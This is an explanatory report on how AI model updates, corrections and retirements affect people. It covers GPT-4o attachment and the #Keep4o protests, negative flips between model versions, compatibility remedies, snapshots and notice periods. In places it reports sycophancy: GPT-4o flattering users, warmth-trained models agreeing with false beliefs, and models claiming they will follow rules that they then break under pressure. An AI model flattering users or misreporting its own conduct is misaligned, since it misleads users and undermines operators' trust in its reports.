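*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, published in 2024, treated the removal as a natural experiment because it reached everyone at a known moment. Researchers can study such an event as if they had arranged it. The study proposed that people would experience the change in their companions' behavior as identity discontinuity, the sense that somebody is no longer the same individual, even though Luka hadn't deleted anyone's companion.

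*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update.

Because the change was abrupt, it is the most likely cause of the increase. But the figures count posts rather than people, and someone in distress may post many times. More than 99% of the posts were about other things even after the update. A fivefold rise from such a low base shows that the change hurt some people badly, but it is weak evidence of how the average user felt. A case study cited by Lai found that some users saw the withdrawal as equivalent to the companion's death.

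Replika's users were already attached when the change came. *Alignment Is Not Enough* also describes an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021. Many of the users in the analysis believed their Replika had its own needs and feelings, which they had to look after. Someone who believes this sees a product update as something the company has done to the companion as well as to the customer.

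### Why no rewrite restores an attachment

Tursio could fix its database tool by rewriting prompts, and a shim can stand in for a Windows function, because software accepts the right output regardless of what produces it.

People who are attached to an AI companion care which model they are talking to. If OpenAI tuned a new model so well that nobody could tell its replies from GPT-4o's in a blind test, users would get back GPT-4o's manner of speech and most of its usefulness as a tool. Someone who thought of GPT-4o as a particular friend might still feel that they were talking to an impostor. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend," and it isn't clear that a closer imitation would have helped.

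Not everyone feels this way. Lai cites Banks's study of the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service because they thought of it as a personality that could move. Others thought of it as bound to that one app and mourned it. Lai found few #Keep4o posts about moving to another service and concluded that most protesters saw GPT-4o as inseparable from OpenAI's system.

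Those people would accept only the old model, so bringing it back in August 2025 worked. That preference also makes this kind of correction awkward. Microsoft could give SimCity the old memory behavior and improve Windows for everybody else. OpenAI could do something similar by keeping GPT-4o available to those who wanted it, as it did until February 2026, but then the people most attached to the flaw would still have it.

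People can get used to a new model or find comfort elsewhere, whereas a program that expects the old format will fail every time until somebody changes it. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement in February and then gradually declined, which could mean that people had adapted or, equally, that they had given up.

### Does attachment count in favor of the flaw?

The protesters' complaint is easy to understand. Many had paid for ChatGPT to use GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed it overnight in August 2025, then permanently in February 2026 with 15 days' notice. Some had relied on it for reasons unrelated to flattery. ITHome, citing Forbes, mentions autistic people who used it to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

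OpenAI had also encouraged the attachment. On the day it introduced GPT-4o, Altman posted the word "her," the title of a film in which a man falls in love with an AI's voice. But during the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Wu reports that an employee who posts as roon wrote in November 2025 that he hoped the model "dies soon."

Users seem to have been as angry about being overruled as about losing GPT-4o. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for it to keep or restore GPT-4o, and only 1% called for compensation or some other specific remedy. Lai found the language of rights in 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used strongly coercive words such as "forced," compared with 15% of the posts that hardly mentioned a loss of choice. Lai's evidence is thin because the number of coercive posts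 is small and a single phrase could put a post in both groups. Her examples of coercive wording include "removed without consent," and her examples of rights language include "consent."

Others think the protest itself showed what was wrong with GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's argument that the model catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes that regulators can control a model's behavior only until attachment to it has spread. Some users may have suffered much worse than hurt feelings. According to Clubic, OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits, and in some cases the person who died had talked with GPT-4o at length about plans for suicide. Courts have not yet decided whether the model contributed to the deaths.

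On this view, it is circular to count users' attachment as a reason to keep the model. Suppose a provider wants to remove a model's habit of praising everything its users do, because the praise misleads them. The praise has also made some of them fond of the model, so removing it will hurt them. If their fondness counted as a reason to keep the praise, the habit would justify itself. A more manipulative habit would produce stronger attachment, so there would be more reason to keep it. In a short version of this circle, users' approval helped train the flattery in the April update and then led OpenAI to release it.

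The argument is sound, but it covers only the attachment that the flaw produced, and nobody has measured how much that was. Altman said that some users had never had anyone support them before. If so, they may have valued the support and put up with the flattery. The campaigners asked for the March 2025 version, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery. Techzine blurs this point by describing the model people missed in August as "overly flattering", a phrase OpenAI had used for an update that lasted only a few days. Still, the earlier versions were not free of the problem. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and it later listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

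The circularity argument also depends on the provider having correctly identified a flaw. A company that wants to stop running an expensive old model could call its customers' loyalty a symptom of the flaw and dismiss every complaint. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it gave ordinary commercial reasons instead of this argument. It cited low use and better replacements, and said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people use. The protesters were entitled to answer these reasons by saying how much they valued the old model.

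Even when users' attachment comes from a real flaw, removing the flaw still distresses them. A doctor whose patient depends on a sedative lowers the dose over weeks, even though the dependence doesn't show that the drug is good for the patient. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o in a day and then, after protests, gave paying customers six months to adjust.

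## Why correcting one behavior changes others

OpenAI removed the flattery from GPT-4o in April 2025 by restoring the whole previous version. It couldn't delete only the flattery, because a language model has no separate part that produces it. A programmer can find and change the lines of code that sort a list, but a model's behavior comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the software multiplies and adds to work out the next word. The same weights help produce replies about tax, poetry and headaches. To correct a behavior, the provider trains the model on examples of what it should do instead, which shifts each weight in whichever direction makes those examples more likely. The shift also affects replies that have nothing to do with the examples.

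A toy model with two weights shows how correcting one behavior can change another. Suppose the model scores each message by adding 0.6 if it is emotional and 0.2 if it asks for an opinion of the user's work, then sends an encouraging reply if the total is above 0.5. Somebody who nervously asks about a bad business plan scores 0.8 and gets praise, while somebody who is grieving scores 0.6 and gets comfort. To stop the undeserved praise, the provider trains the model on messages like the first. Those messages have both features, so training lowers both weights equally, say by 0.2. Both people now score 0.4, so the one with the business plan gets an honest answer, but the grieving person gets no comfort, although no training example mentioned grief.

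Weights of 0.6 and −0.2 would be better, giving the business plan a score of 0.4 and the grieving person 0.6. Training would tend towards weights like these if the provider added examples of grieving people who should get comfort. A provider can therefore protect a behavior it knows about, but by Hyrum's law some users depend on behaviors the provider has never thought to test.

### Counting the answers an update breaks

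Suppose a provider tests two versions of a model on 1,000 questions. The old model gets 800 right and the new one 840. The gain of 40 is the difference between two larger numbers, because the new model gets 90 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 50 wrong that the old one got right. Those 50 are the negative flips, and the negative flip rate is usually one of two fractions:

50 / 800 = 6.25% of the answers that used to be right

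50 / 1,000 = 5% of all questions

Papers use the same name for the share of all questions that flip from right to wrong and for the share of the old model's correct answers that do. The choice matters most when the old model was poor. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all questions. In one of its tests, updating Microsoft's small model Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 produced negative flips on only 2.01% of a set of school math problems. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.41% of them, so the update lost about 59% of Phi 1's correct answers. Hardly anyone would mind here, since Phi 1.5 solved 30%, but dividing by all questions can make a serious loss look small.

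### How many answers real updates break

*MUSCLE* tested a common practice from the early 2020s, operators fine-tuning an open model for one task. The researchers fine-tuned the old base model and its replacement in the same way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, moving from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong, which is about 14% of the answers Llama 1 had got right.

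*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates of open models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. Five were ordinary steps within a family: Llama 3 to 3.1, Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. The paper treats the sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The ranges below cover the five ordinary updates and are shares of the answers the old model got right.

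| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice knowledge | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K, school math | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH, harder math | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP, programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

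Some of the lost answers were to easy questions. Qwen2.5 correctly worked out that a teacher with 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each, earns $7,425 a week. Qwen3 answered $2,925, as if she taught the 5 classes on only one weekday. That update still raised the test score by 3.1 points and lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

The multiple-choice figures overstate the damage. A model that guesses among GPQA's four options is right a quarter of the time, and the old Gemma model got only 127 of 448 questions right (28%). Many of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new model can't be expected to repeat. The math and programming results are better evidence because a model seldom guesses a working program, although the programming tests are small.

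Retraining can also flip some answers without improving the model. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a very simple model to predict credit risk, then trained it again on the same data with a different random starting point and order of examples. Average accuracy was 70.5% both times, but the second model got about 5.5% of the examples wrong that the first had got right.

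A correction should usually break less than these updates did, since most of them replaced far more than one behavior, but it can still cause flips. *FlipGuard* (2024) found flips in preference alignment, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer, and described models that lost earlier knowledge or got worse at following instructions during this training.

On multiple-choice questions, answers the old model was unsure of are more likely to flip, but uncertainty is a poor guide to which programs will. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, explains why uncertain answers might flip more easily. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so if the runner-up is close behind, a slight shift can change the winner. Sheng and Lu tested whether uncertainty predicts flips on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.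 In a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped question, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. A provider therefore can't protect working programs by checking only those the old model was unsure of.

### Ways to keep the old answers

The most direct remedy is to penalize flips during training. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues first stated the problem as a constraint: improve the model while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a set limit. They then relaxed the limit into a penalty based on distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's probabilities. In simplified form, training tries to minimize

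error on the new goal + γ × distance from the old model's answers

where γ sets how much the old answers count. *FlipGuard* adds its penalty only where a negative flip occurs, so that it doesn't hold back the improvements.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) compares several remedies on small models that sort text into categories. In one test, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant and then updated it with 500 more. Training the old model further without any remedy gave 83.2% accuracy, but 2.8% of all test requests flipped from right to wrong. Distillation reduced the flips to 1.5% with no loss of accuracy. On banking questions, it reduced them only from 1.6% to 1.5%. Related methods, which penalize changes to the weights, made training 10% to 90% longer. A provider that wants a different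 balance between the old and new models has to train again.

Schumann and colleagues proposed averaging the weights instead:

final weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

If a weight was 0.4 in the old model and 0.8 in the new one, and α is 0.25, the final weight is 0.7. On the voice requests, this averaging reduced flips to 1.4% and kept accuracy at 83.4%. On the banking questions, it halved flips from 1.6% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.5%. Averaging requires no extra training, and the provider can change α later, for instance if users complain. But in a test where the update added a new category of news story, averaging did no better than retraining from scratch.

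Averaging the weights of the old and new models works only if the new one was trained starting from the old one, since otherwise the average may be a bad model. That rules it out for a move to a separately trained generation, but a correction often starts from the deployed model, so averaging should work there. However, averaging also brings back part of the old model, so if the provider trained the new version to stop flattering people, some of the flattery is likely to return.

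*MUSCLE* uses a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the new model for one task. It starts as a copy of the ordinary adapter for that task. Training then pulls it, word by word, towards the new model where it predicts the right next word and towards the old model where it predicts the wrong one. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, flips on HellaSwag fell by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10% of all questions.

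Accuracy also rose, from 72.91% to 79.53%, perhaps because the adapter combined what the two models knew. The accuracy gain makes the 40% hard to interpret, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually have fewer flips anyway. The method did worse when the new model was much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on the same test, flips rose from 3.09% to 3.33%. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on school math, the adapter lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no flips. The operator also needs a separate adapter for each task and access to the weights of both models, which API-only providers don't normally give.

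The last remedy leaves the new model unchanged and sends risky questions back to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions, chosen by a signal meant to predict flips. The signals they tried were the new model's confidence and measures of how differently the two models rated the same text.

| Update and test | Flips repaired using confidence | Flips repaired by comparing models | Net change in accuracy when comparing models |
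|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school math | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing questions at random would have repaired about 10%. Accuracy hardly changed because the old model also gave wrong answers to some of the questions it took back. Even the Gemma result is small, with 5 of 17 flips repaired and a gain of about three problems out of 164. The researchers also picked the signals after seeing the results, so an operator choosing them in advance would probably do worse. Comparing the models means running both on every question, which takes more compute than running either alone. And when the test included questions the old model had got wrong, as real traffic does, confidence was much worse at identifying flips. On MMLU-Pro it ranked a flip as riskier than another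 question about 60% of the time, down from more than 80%.

### Mistakes that people depend on

All of these remedies try to preserve the old model's correct answers, but Hyrum's law also applies to its mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the earlier example ask for the dates on invoices, and the old model always swaps the day and month on 30 invoices from American suppliers. An operator has written code that swaps them back, so its product gets 830 dates right when the model gets 800. The new model reads those 30 dates correctly, but the operator's code still swaps them, which now makes them wrong. The model now gets 840 dates right instead of 800, while the product gets 810 instead of 830. Under the usual measure, the product's 30 new failures count as improvements, not negative flips.

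Researchers have partly measured such losses. Srivastava and colleagues noted that other parts of a system may have learned to suppress a model's errors, so they proposed a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made. In their credit test it was 78.3%, so more than a fifth of the new model's errors were new even though the training data hadn't changed. Echterhoff and colleagues counted cases where both models are wrong but in different ways. They argue that people learn to cope with a model's mistakes and that new ones upset them. Neither measure counts a mistake that turns into a right answer.

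Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, give a careful rule for deciding when to replace a stored answer, such as the label on a photograph. It compares how probable the new and old answers are, and makes the change only if

probability that the new answer is right / probability that the old answer is right > cost of a negative flip / benefit of a positive flip

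Suppose breaking a right answer does 10 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. If the new label has a 60% chance of being right and the old one has a 30% chance, the ratio is 2, which is below 10, so the old label stays. The rule is sensible for photographs, where a person searching for "dog" wants to find dogs. But it assumes that swapping one wrong answer for another does no harm, and that fixing a wrong answer always helps, which isn't true for the invoice operator.

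A correction causes a further problem because it changes which answers are right. Suppose the old model refused 100 harmless questions from novelists about poisons, and the provider's policy then counted those refusals as correct. The provider later decides they were mistakes. If it trains the model to answer the questions but forgets to update the answer key, its tests will count all 100 new answers as negative flips, even though the correction worked. A training penalty for flips would also push the model back towards refusing. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could similarly carry the old model's biases into the new one, though they didn't study this risk.

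The provider therefore has to regrade the old answers before it can decide which to protect. Regrading is easy for a date on an invoice but much harder for tone, because the same reassuring sentence may be kind to one person and misleading to another. Regrading also doesn't help a clinic that relied on the refusals, since the clinic loses them whether the provider calls them right or wrong.

### Why a warmer model can be a less accurate one

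The best evidence that tone can't easily be separated from other behavior comes from experiments that deliberately changed tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote language models' replies from 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from a Llama with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories.

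The warm models made more mistakes on all four. Error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%, and they rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

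A provider running standard tests would probably have missed this, just as OpenAI's tests did not detect the flattery in April 2025. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on broad knowledge and math, except that the smallest Llama's score dropped on the knowledge test.

To test whether any extra training would have done the same damage, whatever its tone, the researchers trained some models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, brief and unemotional). The peer-reviewed version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*), reports that the cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The researchers conclude that warmth itself probably caused the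 harm, but they accept that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this. The researchers compared warm training with training on the same data without the warm rewriting. Much of the damage appeared in both, so they blame distribution shift, meaning that the new conversations differed from the models' earlier training data. They also found that the effect of warmth varied with the task, the model and the training method. Yet when they rewarded empathy through reinforcement learning, the models became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about beliefs.

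The disagreement matters to a provider that wants a warm and accurate model, because if warmth isn't the main cause of the lost accuracy, better training data might deliver both. It matters less to somebody worried about side effects. If the data caused the loss, then a provider can make a model less accurate just by training it on new conversations, which is how it would make many corrections. Making a model warmer may also be riskier than making it colder. The cold-training results suggest that OpenAI could make a model less gushing with little loss of accuracy, but would need more care to restore the warmth that users missed.

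### How narrowly a provider can edit a model

One way to try to confine a correction is to change fewer weights, and Schumann and colleagues tested two methods that do this. BitFit trains only the bias terms, which are constants the model adds during its calculation. IA3 freezes the existing weights and trains a few new ones that scale the signals passing through the model. On the voice requests, when the update added more data, BitFit produced flips on 2.5% of requests and IA3 on 2.3%, compared with 2.8% when the researchers trained every weight. When the update also added new kinds of request, BitFit produced flips on 3.3% and IA3 on 2.9%, compared with 2.4% for full training, and both methods were less accurate. Training fewer weights did not keep the change in behavior small, because the model still used each trained weight in every answer.

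Schumann and colleagues also mention model editing, in which a second model learns to change the first one's weights to correct a single outdated or false fact. The method suits facts because each has a clear right answer, such as the name of a country's president. It suits a habit like flattery less well, because flattery appears in many different replies and there is no single answer to replace.

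Training a model on a narrow set of examples can still change its behavior in other areas. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure computer code or bad advice began to misbehave much more widely.

Instead of changing the weights, a provider can add a sentence to the system prompt, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o on the first night. The sentence can be deleted immediately, but it can also change behaviors it wasn't meant to change. When Ibrahim and colleagues used the system prompt, rather than training, to make two models warm, accuracy still fell, though less consistently, by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) asked 13 models to play characters and found that in 9 of them, more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions more often. Yet playing any character made most of the models less sycophantic than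 usual, a side effect that would be hard to predict from the instruction.

The tightest control comes from leaving the model unchanged and checking its answers afterward, much as a Windows shim sits between a program and the system. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes ReFrain, a method for models that answer questions about images. A separate check can only replace an answer with an admission that the question can't be answered. The researchers set how often the check replaces answers by measuring how many correct ones it would withhold on a set of images set aside for this. If they allowed a loss of 1%, a model with 800 correct answers would lose about 8, and every answer that wasn't replaced would stay exactly the same.

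Such a check works for a correction that makes a model decline more often. It can't shorten a reply, make it less flattering or supply an answer that the model refused to give. To make those changes, a provider has to change the model or its instructions, and the provider can test only for the side effects it anticipates.

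## Fixed versions, compatibility settings and retirement notices

A provider that can't predict every side effect of a correction can still let the people who depend on its model choose when to adopt it. It can keep the old model running beside the new one while operators test their products, or it can give the new model settings that imitate the old one's style. Old models take up expensive hardware, so the provider eventually retires them, and the people still using them need to know in advance when that will happen.

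### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a dated, unchanging version of a model, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. An operator who pins a snapshot, by using its full name in code, should get the same model until the provider retires it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without the operator changing anything.

Some aliases change models often. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced it in May 2026 and had updated it three times by October 7. OpenAI suggests it for trying out improvements and recommends other models for finished products. An alias can also stay on one model. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose GPT-5 mini snapshot was about to be retired asked whether it would be safe to switch to the plain name gpt-5-mini. The reply was that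 the plain name points to the same snapshot, so switching would not have helped.

Pinning also protects less than it seems to. In another thread, *Deprecation notice*, a user listed the models that would survive the next round of closures, and the three GPT-5.6 models had no date in their names. OpenAI can also change what a model does without changing its name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding error that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and it advised operators who send images to rerun their tests. Few people would want the error back, but the fix reached every operator at once, including any who had already written an instruction to work around the error.

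### Settings that imitate an older manner

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it pointed users to new controls for style, warmth and enthusiasm. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interprets these controls as a replacement for keeping old models. Each extra model lengthens the menu and needs support, testing and safety monitoring, whereas one model with adjustable style and tone needs much less.

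A style setting such as "Friendly" resembles a Windows shim. Both change what one program or user gets without changing the underlying system, and neither can restore what that system no longer permits. For example, a shim can't approve a program's request for administrator rights. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 extra guardrails, partly to discourage the kind of social relationship that users had formed with GPT-4o. The "Friendly" style can restore warm wording, but it doesn't switch off those guardrails.

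A setting is also less exact than a shim. Microsoft reproduced the memory behavior of Windows 95 by recompiling the original code. The equivalent for GPT-4o would be to run GPT-4o. A style setting only steers the new model, whose "friendly" style can differ from GPT-4o's. In a forum post titled *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a user asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.1's way of assisting people while adding new abilities, and to stop making every upgrade a replacement. The request is reasonable but hard to meet, because the same weights produce both the manner and the abilities.

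Operators face the same problem when they move their own instructions to a new model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a written character carries over. They described a rule-abiding office assistant with four firm principles and gave it a diary of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. They gave this text to three open models from different developers and put each through 12 workplace scenarios from regulated industries, in eight variations. The researchers first asked the assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a decision to make and argued with its choice.

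Every model answered that it would follow the rules. Under pressure, with identical instructions, some pairs of models behaved alike and others differed significantly. The character and diary greatly improved compliance on one model and made almost no difference on the other two. The evidence is limited because another AI model did the scoring and the tested models came from separate families. A move between two versions from one provider might change less. Still, an operator can't check a migration by asking the new model whether it will follow the old rules, because it will answer yes whether or not it does.

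### A pinned version keeps the flaw

A snapshot preserves everything about a model, including whatever the provider now considers a mistake. Suppose a provider discovers that its model sometimes reassures people who describe the symptoms of a heart attack. It trains a corrected version and points the alias to it, so operators on the alias get the correction that day. A telehealth company that pinned the old snapshot keeps the fault until it chooses to move or the provider closes the snapshot. If pinned operators send a million messages a day and one in 100,000 triggers the fault, ten people a day get false reassurance, or about 1,800 over a six-month notice period. (These numbers are invented.)

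The operators who pin a version are often those an unexpected change would harm most, and the correction reaches them last. It arrives together with every other change made in the meantime. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to operators still using the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which closes in January 2027, so they will absorb more than two years of changes at once. In principle, the provider could offer them a second snapshot that fixes only the fault, but it can't easily train such a narrow change, and it would have one more model to run. It could also put a filter around the old snapshot, which would reach pinned operators immediately, though it could only block replies and not improve them.

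Users therefore receive corrections as a side effect of retirement, and its timing depends mainly on other things. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI gave much the same reason for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), and said it would generally retire models two generations back. As a result, a recent snapshot with a serious flaw may stay available after a harmless older one is retired.

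OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It also says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so the flaw could persist for those customers.

### How much notice providers give

The three largest providers make different promises about retiring models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also lets customers download a record of their use by model, so they can find programs that still call an old one. OpenAI promises longer notice for most models. Google's terms are looser, as Kim (2026) explains in *When the Model Retires*, a study of how developers respond to retirements. Google publishes the earliest date a model might be retired and sets the actual date later.

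| Provider | Minimum notice | What an old request gets after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | An error |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | An error |
| Google | An "earliest" date for general models, at least 2 weeks for previews | An error or, for some models, a reply from a newer model |

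TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google will take a new approach from December 1, 2026, sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models instead of rejecting them. In effect, the fixed name becomes an alias on the day the model retires. This suits an unmaintained hobby project because it keeps working. An error may be better for a product with code that reads the replies, because the operator notices an error immediately but may not notice a changed answer for weeks.

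OpenAI doesn't always give the longest notice period in its policy. It announced GPT-5's retirement exactly six months ahead. But on October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027, although they appear to be generally available models. It gave no reason in the notice.

People further from the provider get less warning. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice and told them to move by June 1, more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date. ChatGPT users got about a month's notice of GPT-5.6's retirement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that ordinary users don't see most stages of a retirement.

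A long notice period doesn't always encourage operators to move early. When OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement. By August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol instead. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that the recommendation was GPT-6.1 Sol in November and GPT-6.2 Sol by December 1. An operator who waited until the last fortnight before the shutdown got the newest model with one migration. Operators who followed OpenAI's advice on chatgpt-4o-latest moved to gpt-5.1-chat-latest by February 2026, then had to migrate again when OpenAI shut that down in July.

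### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term. It acknowledges that retirement forces people who value a particular model to switch to another, stops researchers from comparing it with later ones, and carries risks for safety and the welfare of the models. It hopes to make past models available again but gives no date.

Storing a model is far cheaper than running it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, whereas answering requests ties up expensive chips. The promise to preserve a model is therefore easy to keep, and it lets the provider restore the old model if a correction proves to be a mistake. It doesn't help an operator whose requests have just started failing. For someone attached to a model, it means the loss may not be final. GPT-4o's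 supporters have asked OpenAI for a similar promise.

### The shutdown of October 23, 2026

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a list of models on a single day in October. The list had 12 entries, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the first GPT-4o snapshot, along with five groups of models that customers had fine-tuned. Kim calls it the largest notice of this kind so far.

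*Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days after the shutdown that it had gone ahead on schedule. Programs that still use the old names now get an error. Batista warns that third-party software may hide the model's name in a settings field, so an operator can depend on a retired model without typing its name anywhere. The article doesn't report how many programs failed. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the day's closures, although it refers readers to a separate page for retirements.

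Retiring o3-mini and o4-mini together is awkward for OpenAI. In April 2025, when o4-mini was new, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders on why the company wasn't yet retiring o3-mini. Sanders expected o4-mini to be much better, but said that nobody could prevent every regression, especially for prompts "tuned to the quirks of the older model." He also said that OpenAI generally didn't want to force developers to swap models every few months. Developers who stayed on o3-mini then had another 18 months to use it, and those who moved to o4-mini lost access to that model on the same day.

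Customers with fine-tuned models were in the worst position. A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does, and the customer has to train a new one. But OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training from January 6, 2027.

### What developers did when models disappeared

Kim's study is the first large measurement of how developers respond to these notices. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program, each with a short message) that mentioned a retired model together with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated." The search found 22,555 commits made between 2024 and September 2026 in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those involved models that had already shut down. The October closures came too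 late for the timing results.

Two graduate researchers read 300 of the matched commits and judged that only 62% were real migrations. The others mostly updated lists of models or mentioned a name in passing. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted for them, which raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to 82%. To illustrate with invented rates, if 40% of 28 matches before the shutdown and 71% of 72 matches after it were real, about 11 and 51 migrations would remain, and 51 of 62 is 82%.

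Kim's abstract describes late migrations as made "after the application had started failing," but the researchers classed only 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a product in use. They classed 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned and 14% as tidying up lists. If those shares hold for the whole set, about a third of all real migrations were repairs to something that had failed (40% of the 82% that were late). Some developers may have had a failure and not mentioned it. Others had probably stopped using the model in time and deleted its name later.

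Only 9% of the late fixes arrived within a week of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. In 14 of 180 real migrations (8%), the program had hidden the failure, for example by turning the error into an apology to the user or, in a dog-identification program, by labeling every dog a golden retriever.

### Does longer notice help?

After the adjustment, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The lowest share was 13%, for OpenAI's Assistants API, which closed in August 2026 after a year's notice. Kim estimates that the odds of migrating after shutdown fall by roughly three-quarters each time the notice period is multiplied by about 2.7. Kim concludes that notice length is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break.

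The figures for individual retirements are less consistent. The table uses unadjusted figures, so the share for the Assistants API is 14% here.

| What closed | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
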